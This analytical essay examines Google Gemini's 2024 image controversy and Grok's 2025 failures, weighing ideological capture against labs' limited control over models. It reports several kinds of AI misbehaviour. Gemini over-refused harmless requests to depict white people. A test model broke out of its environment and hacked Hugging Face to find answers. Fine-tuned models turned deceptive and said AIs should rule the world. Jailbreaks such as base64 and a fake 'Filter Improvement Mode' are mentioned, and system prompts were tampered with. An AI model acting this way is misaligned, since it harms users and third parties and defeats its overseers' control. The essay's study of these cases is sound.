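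Solana also wrote that the Responsible AI team had "really championed" the rewriting system, while the Trust and Safety staff were more pragmatic. This is the most direct evidence that people whose job was ethics had shaped Gemini's pictures. But it comes from anonymous employees, some of whom may have wanted to blame another department, and it doesn't explain why the team supported the system. The team may have wanted to change how people see history, or it may have wanted the easiest fix for image models that kept drawing chief executives as white men.

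### What Google's technical report shows

Chau cited several sections of Google's technical report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), as proof, and called section 7.4.1.2 "the smoking gun". His section numbers and quotations are accurate, but he misunderstood the sentences he quoted.

Chau began with section 6.3 of the report, which he said documented the methods that gave Gemini its ideological bias. The section describes the standard way of turning a raw language model into a chatbot. Google collects typical requests and trains the model on good example answers. Human raters then compare answers, and Google uses their ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers in further training. A company could use this process to instill political opinions or to teach a chatbot to write better Python, and nothing in the section concerns politics. Chau also expanded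 the abbreviation RM as "Reinforcement Mechanism", although the report spells it out as "Reward Model".

He thought he had found "extremely ideological datasets" in section 7.4.1.2 that taught Gemini to put anti-white bias above the facts. The section describes tests that Google used to measure bias in the finished models. Two of them, Winogender and Winobias, test whether the model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Given a sentence such as "The engineer told the client that she would finish the design on Friday", a model that relies on stereotypes may decide that "she" is the client. The right answer is the engineer, because engineers are the ones who finish designs, so the model has to read accurately but doesn't need a political opinion.

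Chau's main quotation from the section is Google's remark that its models quickly reached scores close to 99% on most of these tests, so the company needed new ones. Scores that high mean that the models answered nearly every question correctly and the tests could no longer tell a good model from a better one, but Chau read the 99% as "near total ideological conformity". The ellipsis in his quotation replaces the sentence in which Google suggests that more capable models may be less prone to such harms.

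Another result in the same section is direct evidence against Chau's claim that Google trained Gemini to oppose stereotypes whether or not they were true. A third test, the Bias Benchmark for QA, scores models from −1 if they always counter stereotypes to +1 if they always reinforce them. If Chau were right, the score should have been well below zero. Google reports an average close to zero. This is only one test of written answers, but it is the only evidence in the section about whether the models tended to counter or reinforce stereotypes.

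The link to President Biden is weaker still. Chau wrote that Google directly attributed "the composition of these groups" to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and concluded that the government had probably helped to push Gemini to the left. The order appears in a later section, 7.4.4.1, about outside organisations that Google invited to test its largest model. Google chose them for their expertise in several areas, including some named in the order, in companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and in the declaration from an international summit at Bletchley Park. The list begins with AI systems that copy themselves, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, though it also includes "representational and distributional harms", followed by "neutrality and factuality". The outside groups designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently of Google. The order therefore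 had some influence on which dangers they tested for, but the passage doesn't show that the government influenced what Google trained its models to say.

More basically, the sections Chau cites cover models that take in text, images and video and respond in text, while the pictures came from a different model, Imagen 2. The report also doesn't describe the rewriter at all.

Other passages in *Gemini* would have supported Chau's argument better. In section 7.2, Google says it tries to reduce bias through guidelines on "providing content that reflects our global user base", which is close to Krawczyk's defence of the pictures. Section 7.3 describes how Google taught its models what to refuse. Staff listed about 20 types of harm, gathered requests that might lead to each one, and used versions of the company's content policy to revise the model's answers. Chau was right that people at Google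 decided what counted as harmful and trained that decision into the chatbot. But the same section also says the model should not take sides on controversial subjects such as elections, and Google says it tested for neutrality and "parity". Gemini's answers about children and natural rights suggest that this part of the training did not work.

Section 7.3 also suggests how the racial refusals could have arisen by accident. To produce examples of harmful requests, Google gave a language model a policy, such as the one on hate speech, along with words describing a particular demographic group. If many of the resulting requests read as if white supremacists had written them, a chatbot trained on them might learn to treat a request for "a white family" as a warning sign but accept one for "a Black family". That would fit Raghavan's statement that the model had misread harmless requests as sensitive.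 This is only a conjecture, but it shows that the chatbot could have learned to treat racial groups differently without a rule telling it to.

### Margaret Mitchell's reply

Those who claimed that ideology had captured Google's ethics work blamed people who work on AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell, who had founded Google's Ethical AI team, defended them in Time, arguing that Google had skipped one of the basic methods of her field.

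The method starts with a list of *foreseeable uses*. Before building a system, its developers ask who will use or misuse it, and for what, then decide how it should behave in each case. Mitchell had drawn up a chart for this years earlier, and she filled it in with examples for Gemini. A user may want a historically accurate picture or a deliberately diverse one, make an ambiguous request, or be trying to cause harm. A team that has written down these cases knows its system must distinguish them. Google appeared to have treated them all as one case. Mitchell saw the same failure in the AI-generated pornography of Taylor Swift that had spread shortly before, because the makers of those tools had not planned for an obvious misuse.

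After listing the uses, developers work out which errors are likely in each one and which groups will suffer most from them. Mitchell thought Google had largely got this step right. It had foreseen that an image model would draw too many white people in neutral or flattering roles, and had probably added a component to correct for it. In her view, everybody at the company could imagine a scandal about bias in favour of white people, because Google was already notorious for photo software that had labelled Black people as gorillas. Planning for the context of a request was subtler work, and nobody could picture the headline if it went wrong. She therefore used the fear of bad press that Thompson had first suspected to explain why Google did one step and neglected the other.

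Finally, she asked why nobody had done the other half. She wrote that people trained in social science, cognitive science or the study of how humans use computers are good at foreseeing uses, but that technology companies tend to give them less power than engineers. She said she was guessing that this had happened with Gemini, and she had been out of the company for three years. She also had an interest in the answer, since Google had fired her and she proposed giving more authority to people with her skills.

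Her account explains the Vikings and popes well, because a team that had listed "historical scenes" would have had to decide how to handle them. It explains the refusals less well, because anyone could foresee without a chart that users would ask for a white person. It is also hard to reconcile with Solana's report that the Responsible AI team championed the rewriter, unless that team lacked the skills she had in mind or had no say in the final design.

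Mowshowitz accepted that the failure was largely one of competence, and that Google may have sidelined the people who knew how to do this work wisely. But he argued that competent people can deliver a good result only if the company intends one. In his view, Google had trained Gemini to classify many ordinary requests as harmful, and had deliberately overridden what users plainly wanted. Better planning would not have corrected that, because the staff would have been planning for the wrong goal.

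Phan, who studies race and gender in algorithms, replied to the critics more sharply. She thought a brittle technical fix had broken in a predictable way, and that the critics' readiness to see a conspiracy revealed more about them than about Google. She called their attitude "paranoid whiteness" and linked it to fears of immigrants replacing white people. In her view, it also drew attention away from the real mistreatment of minority workers in AI companies. Her description fits some of the accounts that spread the pictures, including the one that used an antisemitic code. But her account doesn't fully answer the claim that ideology had captured Google's ethics work. The critics' motives don't settle what Google did, and a brittle fix to the image requests doesn't explain why the chatbot refused to draw white people when users asked for them.

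### The ethics team that Google broke up

In January 2024, just before Gemini began drawing people, Google reorganised the small team that reviewed its AI projects against the company's ethical principles. The Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, had carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, suddenly left that role in January. Chen (2024), in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, reported that 10% of the team would stay and 90% would move to trust and safety. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* gives the same figure and adds that the change left employees doubting Google's commitment to responsible AI. The three accounts share so many details that they probably come from a single report, but Google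 did not dispute the reorganisation when it replied that the work would continue in a stronger form. Chen's article appeared on 1 February, the day Google launched the image feature.

In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former senior employee described the team's weakness. The source said that reviewers had judged Bard unsafe before its release, and that Gennai had edited their responses and sent the product to leadership anyway. Gennai defended the decision by saying that Bard was only a preview, so the usual review steps did not apply. The source also said that executives had stopped caring about fairness and bias because Google was losing to ChatGPT. Reviewers could ask a product team to run tests, but the team could refuse. Staff were promoted for launching products, and some reviewers had no technical background. Google told Fox Business that these were old claims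 from one former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

This evidence supports Mitchell's account more than Chau's. If ethics staff had controlled Gemini, they would be unlikely to have lost an argument about releasing its predecessor and then had their team broken up by Google. The evidence also supports Solana's description of a company in which nobody had clear responsibility.

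RESIN's reorganisation doesn't entirely clear Google's ethics staff. RESIN belonged to Google's compliance office and reviewed products built by others. The Responsible AI team that Solana's sources blamed appears to have been a separate group, and a company can weaken its reviewers while leaving the designers of a diversity rule alone. Most of RESIN's members also kept their jobs, in a department that worked on the same kinds of problem. The reorganisation came only weeks before the launch, when Google had probably built most of the feature, so at most it may have removed a last chance to catch the fault.

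### What Google intended

Google meant Gemini to draw a range of people by default, as Raghavan and Krawczyk both said. Critics who call this political have a point, since deciding how varied an imaginary crowd should be involves a judgement about what is fair. But even Mowshowitz, who criticized what Google did, thought some correction was right.

The evidence does not show that anyone wanted Black Nazis or Asian Founding Fathers. The pictures embarrassed the company, and Black German soldiers don't serve any progressive aim. But if Solana's sources are right, some staff heard warnings and went ahead anyway. That would be negligence, and it may have been partly political, because a team that worried only about pictures with too many white people would not have treated the opposite error as urgent.

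The refusals are the hardest part to explain innocently. Google denied that it wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group. But Solana heard from several people that, even after the scandal, the Gemini team thought its mistake had been offending people of colour with images of Black and Asian Nazis, and did not see the missing white people as a problem. If so, Leslie's theory of a blind spot fits the team better than Chau's theory of a deliberate campaign. On this reading, the team had not set out to remove white people from Gemini's pictures, but it wasn't looking for that failure and was slow to recognise it when users pointed it out.

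A written rule against drawing white people would prove Chau's version. If one exists, it would probably be in the long diversity "preamble" behind the rewriter's training. Solana's sources told him about that document, but he did not print it.

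## The claim that labs cannot reliably specify what a model values

In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it was perhaps a bad thing if the leading AI companies couldn't control their own products. Safety commentators later used this argument to explain the images of Vikings that Gemini produced fourteen months after his essay. The essay anticipates the *specification reading* of the Gemini controversy, which is that Google failed to state, build in or test for the behaviour it wanted.

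### Six thousand corrections

OpenAI had tried hard to stop ChatGPT from making racist remarks, even when journalists tried to trick it into making them. Its main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings that Google also used for Gemini. Alexander pointed out that RLHF does more than add special cases, because training a model not to praise racism also makes it less likely to praise sexism. But when Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, used similar training to keep violence out of a story-writing model, it had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, and that the rate might never reach zero.

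ChatGPT also failed in ways that no person would. Users got forbidden answers by writing their requests in base64, which encodes data as text, or by telling the chatbot that it was in a "Filter Improvement Mode", which OpenAI had never created. It could explain eloquently how it was supposed to behave and then do something else. Alexander thought this disproved the old reassurance that an AI does only what its programmers tell it to do. He was slightly more open to the idea that a more intelligent AI would do what its programmers meant, but he did not find ChatGPT an encouraging example.

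Alexander also worried that training could cause problems even when it works. He assumed that OpenAI wanted answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims can conflict. When someone asked ChatGPT about the average heights of men and women, it gave an inoffensive but false answer, apparently because the question resembled an offensive one. Alexander predicted that careless training would move a chatbot in a circle, because penalising unhelpful answers would produce more false ones, and penalising false answers would produce more offensive ones.

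Gemini fits that prediction well. Google started with image models that drew nearly everyone white, and its attempt to correct this produced historically inaccurate images. Google made the correction mostly by rewriting users' requests rather than through RLHF, so Alexander had foreseen the trade-off but not the mechanism.

OpenAI soon conceded part of his point. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted an OpenAI post about ChatGPT in which the company called fine-tuning "imperfect" and admitted that it sometimes "falls short of our intent". The post gave readers reason to expect a failure like Gemini's from some company, though not that specific failure.

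### Wong and Asimov's robots

Yishan Wong drew a similar conclusion from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Benzinga's *Google's Gemini Debacle Is Bigger Than 'Woke' Squabbles, Former Reddit CEO Says* quotes part of his thread of 23 February 2024, in which he compared Gemini with Asimov's robots. The robots must obey three laws meant to keep people safe. When they do something unexpected and sometimes frightening, people panic and ask whether the machines are trying to kill them. It turns out that the robots were following their laws all along, and that nobody had worked out everything the laws would lead to. In the later novels, the robots derive a "Zeroth Law" of their own and conclude that they should irradiate the Earth so that people will leave and colonise the galaxy.

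Wong accepted that Google might have had the right idea when it designed Gemini's rules, but he was alarmed that sensible rules could backfire so unpredictably. He thought people arguing about wokeness were missing this.

The comparison with Asimov's robots shows how a rule can defeat its own purpose without anyone meaning harm, but it is a weaker illustration of unpredictability. Asimov's robots reason from a law to a conclusion that would have astonished the people who wrote it. A rule to vary the ethnicity of everyone in a picture also applies to Vikings and medieval kings, so anyone who had thought about such cases while reading it could have predicted the results. The refusals to draw white people are closer to Asimov's stories, because nobody outside Google has found a rule that plainly required them.

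Alberto Romero made Wong's point in more technical language. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?*, he called the pictures a case of *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of an objective but misses the intended result. He thought a company could defend a preference for diversity as a design choice, but that nobody, including Google's bureaucracy, wants to be wrong about history. He concluded that AI companies do not know how to steer their models well. Specification gaming usually refers to a system that discovers a loophole during training, such as a game-playing program that collects points without finishing the race. Gemini's rewriter did not need a loophole, since drawing an Indian Viking was the most straightforward way to comply.

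### Mowshowitz's argument

Zvi Mowshowitz gave the specification reading its fullest form. Spread over his two posts, his argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Google released one of its most advanced models with behaviour that the people who trained it did not want.
2. Simple, ordinary requests brought the behaviour out. Users did not need a *jailbreak*, a request worded to get round a model's restrictions.
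3. Google had a reputation for holding products back until they were ready, so its checks should have been better than most.
4. Companies therefore cannot count on their present methods and checks to give a model the behaviour they intend, even in easy cases.

The second premise is mostly right, but Mowshowitz put it too strongly when he wrote that Gemini behaved this way repeatedly and reliably, without any tricks. That fairly describes the images of Swedish women and popes. But Gemini drew the 1943 soldiers in response to a misspelled request, after refusing an earlier one, and a reporter for The Verge who asked for the Founding Fathers got almost exclusively white men.

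The premise about Google's caution is the weakest of the three. Google had been slow to release AI products, sometimes to its disadvantage, but by February 2024 it was rushing to catch up with ChatGPT. A former employee claimed that it had already released Bard over its reviewers' objections. Mowshowitz knew about the rush and thought it made matters worse, because if competition could make even Google careless, nobody should expect other companies to stay careful. That inference is reasonable, but it also means that Gemini provides little evidence about what a careful laboratory could achieve with the same methods.

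The first premise drew the obvious reply that the people in charge of Gemini's behaviour got exactly what they wanted. One of Mowshowitz's two answers was to give the team the benefit of the doubt, because he thought it had missed its own target. Google's apology and its decision to stop Gemini from generating any pictures of people support him, although a company would also disown a result it had liked until the public saw it.

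He also answered that an intended result would still be a failure, because being able to put values into a model doesn't protect anyone if the people who choose those values choose badly or want something different from everyone else.

Mowshowitz called the pictures alarming whether or not Google intended them, which was reasonable because he was listing reasons to worry about AI. But they are evidence that labs cannot get the behaviour they ask for only if Google did not intend them. If Google wanted the pictures and got them, then it could specify what it wanted, and the problem was who was giving the orders. One LessWrong commenter objected that people in the field had always dismissed the question of whom an AI should be aligned to. That question becomes the main one if Google intended the pictures.

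### A bad rule, bad learning and a missing test

Even if Google did not intend the result, "Google failed to get what it wanted" could mean three quite different things.

Google may have written a *bad rule*, one that produces the wrong result even when a system follows it perfectly. Or the rule may have been good, but the model learned to do something else in training, which is *bad learning*. Or there may have been a *missing test*, so that nobody at Google saw the behaviour before the public did. A missing test cannot cause a fault, but it lets one reach users. A company can rewrite a bad rule in an afternoon and add a test in a week, but bad learning is harder to fix if nobody knows why the model learned what it did.

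The historical pictures seem to have resulted from a bad rule. Google said its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The experiment by Wan and colleagues supports this, since DALL-E 3 also became less accurate when it followed an instruction to be diverse regardless of context.

Users also extracted text that they took to be part of Gemini's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's message. A reader commenting on thezvi, Mowshowitz's Substack newsletter, quoted it as "specify different ethnic terms if I forgot to do so". If the text is genuine, Google made the instruction depend on whether the user mentioned ethnicity, when it should have depended on whether the request left ethnicity open. Somebody who asks for a medieval English king has not forgotten to specify his ethnicity, because the request already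 implies that he should be white.

Flawed training could have made the pictures worse. If the diversity preamble that Solana's sources described made an exception for history but the rewriter's training examples did not, the model learned a worse rule than the one Google wrote. Nobody outside the company can check whether this happened.

Bad learning is a more plausible explanation for the refusals. Google said that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended", which describes training that spread too far. As Alexander's essay explains, RLHF is practical only because a model generalises from examples, so a few thousand corrections affect millions of possible answers. The company does not choose how the model generalises. Training Gemini to refuse hateful requests could therefore have made it refuse harmless ones too.

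Researchers have since shown how far such generalisation can go. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming, according to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2025) reproduces in *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*. The effect appeared in several models and was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open Chinese model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but it was inconsistent, and the same model sometimes behaved normally. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a chatbot trained this way told researchers that AIs should rule the world and that it wished to kill people who threatened it. One of the researchers called the discovery totally accidental.

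This research makes it more believable that Gemini's refusals were accidental, but it doesn't establish that they were. The researchers knew exactly what they had put into their models. Outsiders have never seen Gemini's training examples, so they can't tell whether somebody intended the refusals or the model applied an instruction more broadly than intended.

Google's launch announcement did not list historical accuracy among its concerns. Another of Mowshowitz's Substack readers suggested how this might have happened. In the reader's scenario, a manager wants an image generator to pass test cases that other people wrote, and an engineer who doesn't want to work all weekend adds a crude instruction that makes the tests pass. This was only a guess, but it shows why the choice of tests matters. If the tests measure only how varied the people in the pictures are, a rule that varies everybody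 will pass. Mowshowitz likewise complained that Google was afraid of mistakes in only one direction.

Sergey Brin's admission of poor testing, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in March 2024, supports this diagnosis. Asking for "a white family" and "a Black family" and comparing the results would have taken a minute, so either nobody did it or somebody did and nobody worried about the result. In the second case, Google had the test result and launched anyway. If Solana's sources are right that colleagues had warned the Gemini team about the historical pictures, Google also knew about problems like the Vikings before launch.

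Brin also admitted that Google did not know why its model leaned left, which is better evidence that labs cannot reliably specify a model's values than anything in the pictures. By his account, the model had acquired something like a political outlook that nobody had asked for and whose source Google couldn't trace. As a Google founder, Brin had an obvious interest in denying intent, and he had come out of retirement to work on AI, so he may not have known what every team had done. But he had less reason to volunteer that Google didn't understand its own product.

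Gemini's historical images show that Google wrote a bad rule and either did not test it or ignored the results. Gemini's refusals and political answers probably show that the model learned the wrong things in training. The images made the controversy famous, but they are the weakest evidence in it that labs lack the means to control their models.

### Whether Gemini only did as it was told

Nate Silver objected that Gemini had done exactly what Google told it to do. The Substack reader who quoted the system prompt went further and called Gemini an example of "perfect AI alignment". He thought Google's engineers had inserted the instruction on purpose to head off accusations of bias, and that the only surprise was the public's reaction. But he conceded that they had overdone it "a lot", so even on his account Google did not get quite what it wanted.

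Silver's own posts also leave some doubt about whether Gemini was working as designed. On 25 February, according to Stratechery, he reproduced one of its stranger written answers himself, then said that Gemini was "several months away from being ready for prime time" and that its release was astounding. By then, though, he was talking about its text and not its pictures.

Alexander later answered the general form of this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* (July 2026), which discusses a much more serious case. During a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where Alexander says it expected to find the answers. (METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents involved had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.) Some people said the AI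 had only done what it was told. Alexander agreed that in a sense it had, since OpenAI had told it to solve the problem and presumably hadn't thought to forbid robbing another company. "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" he wrote. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, an AI is also following instructions when it converts the whole world into paperclips, because someone told it to make as many as possible.

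A system can follow its instructions and still be misaligned, so Silver's objection doesn't refute the specification reading by itself. But it matters how much the system added to its instructions. OpenAI's model, like the paperclip AI, received a goal and found a means that its makers had never mentioned. Gemini's rewriter was told to vary people's ethnicity and did so, adding almost nothing. Silver is therefore right about the pictures, and they are a poor example of the danger Alexander had in mind.

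Silver's argument is weaker on the refusals. A default that makes every group of people diverse does not include an instruction to decline a request for a white couple, and Google denied having wanted that. Silver could reply that there must have been a separate instruction, and there may have been, but he would be inferring it from the chatbot's behaviour, just as Google's defenders infer an accident.

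### Whether an easy repair refutes the argument

Other critics thought Mowshowitz was making too much of a fault that any competent engineer could fix. Google improved some of Gemini's answers within days, and Brin said in early March that a user who tried it again would find it "at least 80% better". This estimate, he added, referred to the test cases Google had covered, but the original trouble had come from untested cases.

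Mowshowitz agreed that the fault was fixable and proposed a repair. Before changing a user's request for a picture, the system would query the text model about how often one would expect to see a given kind of person in that setting. It would then adjust the request by whatever formula the company preferred. A text model can estimate roughly who lived in medieval England and who walks dogs today. Google's mistake, in his view, was to override that common sense by hand instead of using it. The extra query would take little computation compared with generating the picture, and he suspected that he and one engineer could get the system working in a day.

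But he denied that this answered his argument, because a method of controlling AI has to work in practice, at companies with deadlines, office politics and blind spots. He wrote that anyone whose plan for safe AI assumes large companies will not make stupid mistakes has a terrible model of how companies work.

He also argued that the weakness of the methods contributed to the mistake. If Google had been able to correct the bias towards white people without causing new problems, it would presumably have done so. This is hard to reconcile with his estimate that two people could build a fix in a day. Such a fix was within Google's reach in 2024, and OpenAI had already published a conditional version of the rule. For the pictures, at least, Google must either not have looked for a better method or not have thought it needed one.

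Mowshowitz's reply therefore saves his argument by changing its claim from "labs cannot specify what they want" to "labs under commercial pressure often will not manage to". Gemini is good evidence for the new claim, which may be worrying enough. But the new claim is about management, so better management could make it false without any advance in AI research.

### Ninety-nine per cent and the rest

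Mowshowitz did not think it would be hard to build a solution that was about 99% accurate, if it could use a little extra computing and users determined to fool it could sometimes succeed. Building one that works at least 99.99% of the time, resists jailbreaks and needs little extra computing would be "incredibly hard". Companies can already come close to never producing certain things, such as sexual images of children, but they do it by also blocking many harmless pictures that resemble the forbidden ones. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone would find an easy solution within a year that avoided stupid refusals, misplaced diversity and a worrying lack of diversity all at once.

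If a million people a day ask for a picture, a 99% success rate gives 10,000 failures a day and a 99.99% rate gives 100. If every 6,000 corrections halve the failure rate, as Alexander's guess about Redwood's experience suggests, reducing it by a factor of 100 would take log₂ 100, or about 6.6, halvings, which is roughly 40,000 corrections. This is only an illustration, since Redwood was training a small story-writing model and nobody knows whether the halving would continue. Mistakes also get harder to find as they become rarer.

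Mowshowitz's doubt about an easy solution has held up for images. Google took six months rather than a day to bring back images of people, presumably because it wanted something much better than 99%. Two years after the controversy, Balestri found that a Google model drew almost every unspecified person as white, the lack of diversity that the original rule was supposed to fix. Google may have decided that too little variety was the safer mistake, but that still doesn't solve all three problems, which Mowshowitz doubted anyone would do.

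Evidence on the 99% figure is scattered because most published failures are reported as incidents, without measured rates. Alexander mentions one exception in a footnote to his article on Hugging Face. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently opened a calculator and added one and one on about 5% of unrelated questions, apparently because training had somehow rewarded it for using the calculator. A test that looked only at the answers would have missed this. The behavior did no harm, but it is a clear case of bad learning in a leading company's product, long after Gemini, and it happened five times as often as a 99% standard would allow.

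Reliability also matters more than it did in 2024, because models now carry out long tasks instead of answering single requests. If a model has a 99% chance of keeping to its rules at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.99% per step, that chance rises to 99% over 100 steps but falls back to 37% over 10,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mistakes are not independent. A model that has misunderstood its task will tend to keep misunderstanding it. The attack on Hugging Face involved many thousands of separate actions, so it falls at the long end of this range.

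People disagree about how to describe that attack much as they disagreed about Gemini. Alexander listed the mitigating facts: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual restrictions, and it may have set up the test environment badly. He still considered it a textbook case of an AI pursuing success in ways that its makers did not intend. The computer scientist Cal Newport saw nothing fundamentally surprising in it. He argued that language models are unpredictable, as anyone who uses a chatbot knows, and that OpenAI "wasn't sufficiently careful, and got burned". Newport blames a missing safeguard, while Alexander blames bad learning. But Newport takes for granted that a leading company's model will do things the company did not ask for, which is most of what Wong and Mowshowitz were trying to establish in 2024.

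The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a broader version of the claim in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It quotes two OpenAI researchers, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote in 2023 that nobody had a solution for steering a superintelligent AI, because RLHF depends on human supervision and people won't be able to supervise something much smarter than themselves. Google's problem was different. People could easily supervise Gemini once they looked at its output, since anyone could see what was wrong with a Black Viking or a refusal to draw a white family.

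## What Grok's failures in 2025 showed

Either politics or crude engineering could have left too few white people in Gemini's pictures, so the Gemini case alone cannot show which caused the failure. Critics said that Google's staff leaned left, but the staff were also correcting a known bias towards white faces. A company whose owner wanted the opposite politics makes a better test. Elon Musk has promoted xAI's chatbot Grok since 2023 as the "anti-woke" and "objective" alternative to products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fast Company (2025).

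If the capture reading is right, a lab's errors will follow the politics of whoever controls how the model is adjusted. Grok should therefore err to the right, by roughly as much as those people want, and they should be slow to see anything wrong. If the specification reading is right, adjustments will overshoot whatever the politics behind them, so a push to the right should produce results that embarrass the person who ordered it. The two readings predict nearly the same direction of error, since someone has to choose a direction before the model can go too far in it, but they differ on whether the model will go further than that person wanted.

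### "White genocide", May 2025

xAI had a small scandal in February 2025, when users reading Grok's system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He told users that Musk had played no part and that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported.

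Grok's next failure was much more obvious. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* described how, for several hours on Wednesday 14 May, Grok answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the debunked claim that white farmers there are victims of a genocide. A user who posted a video of a kitten playing with water got a reply about it, as did one who asked about a baseball pitcher. The claim was in the news because the Trump administration was admitting white South Africans as refugees and Musk had accused his home country of genocide, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025).

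Grok kept bringing up Musk's claim of white genocide in South Africa but did not reliably support it. One reply noted that South African courts had called the claim "imagined". Another, which VentureBeat reproduced, dismissed it for lack of evidence and speculated about why Musk wouldn't retract it.

xAI explained itself the next day. At about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, telling it to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI reversed it, promised further checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.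 It did not name the person responsible.

AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reproduces an instruction, supplied by Grok, to accept the genocide story as real and to reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated", but warns that the chatbot may have invented it. If the text is genuine, the irrelevant replies followed the instruction, but the flat denials contradicted it. The fault would then be a bad rule that, like Google's instruction to vary people's ethnicity, applied to requests it shouldn't have. UnHerd quoted the investor Paul Graham, who thought the replies resembled "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch".

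### "MechaHitler", July 2025

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend xAI also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Some early results were merely partisan, as when Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that the shift came from the new system prompt.

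Grok's answers then got much worse. When asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, it named Jewish executives. It then praised Hitler, wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real person, and called itself "MechaHitler". Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of these posts in *No, Grok, No*, written on 9 July, and cautioned that users had worked to provoke them. Messages to Grok could also contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot might not show the whole request. Mowshowitz conceded that describing Grok as "proclaiming itself MechaHitler" exaggerated what had happened, though "only a bit".

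In its apology xAI blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had accidentally brought back a set of retired instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, or until about three the next afternoon. xAI had found the harmful lines through *ablations*, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduced the three it blamed:

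- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

Only one of these lines concerns politics. By xAI's account, the other two made Grok copy whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. Musk had made a similar point on 9 July, when he said Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". xAI suspended the bot's replies, deleted the retired code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI had already removed the line about politically incorrect claims on the Tuesday.

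Mowshowitz, writing before the apology, doubted that the line about political incorrectness could have caused this alone. He was confident that adding it to the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar, and he presumed that xAI had also fine-tuned the model. xAI denied this in its apology, quoted by The Blaze, saying the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". Mowshowitz's own post supports xAI's account in one respect, since by all the reports he had seen, the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public bot did not. But on the day of the apology, Musk complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". In a post reproduced by Maginative, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both "woke libtard cuck and mechahitler".

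Both accounts may be partly right, because a prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned. Either way, the partisan answers of the holiday weekend came outside the 16 hours. xAI apologised for the Hitler posts, but Musk had advertised the update that came before them. This suggests the company regretted how far Grok had gone more than the direction it had taken.

### Musk's intentions and xAI's methods

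The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who worry chiefly about superintelligent AI, compared Grok with Gemini in a footnote to their May article. They called the Gemini pictures "another famous prompt screw-up" and attributed them to a version of the instruction that users had extracted from the chatbot. They stated this as fact, though Google never confirmed the wording.

Their main concern was an owner who steers a model's politics more skilfully. Training a model to hold a set of values takes weeks or months, they wrote, which doesn't suit "the passing whims of an impulsive CEO", so the most flagrant abuses so far had been quick changes to the prompt. A patient company could build its politics into a model through fine-tuning, and the public might never notice. This weakens Grok as a test, because people hear about political steering mainly when it goes wrong, so a collection of scandals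 will always seem to favour the specification reading.

Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda and is not part of the safety camp, found the May replies ironic. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, she observed that Grok was doing what Musk had accused Google of doing. In 2024 he had been glad that the pictures exposed Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming", and a senior Google executive had spent an hour on the phone assuring him that the company would fix them. When his own chatbot failed, he at first posted about other things. By July he was blaming Grok's compliance and bad training data, which is the specification reading, although he had applied the capture reading to Google.

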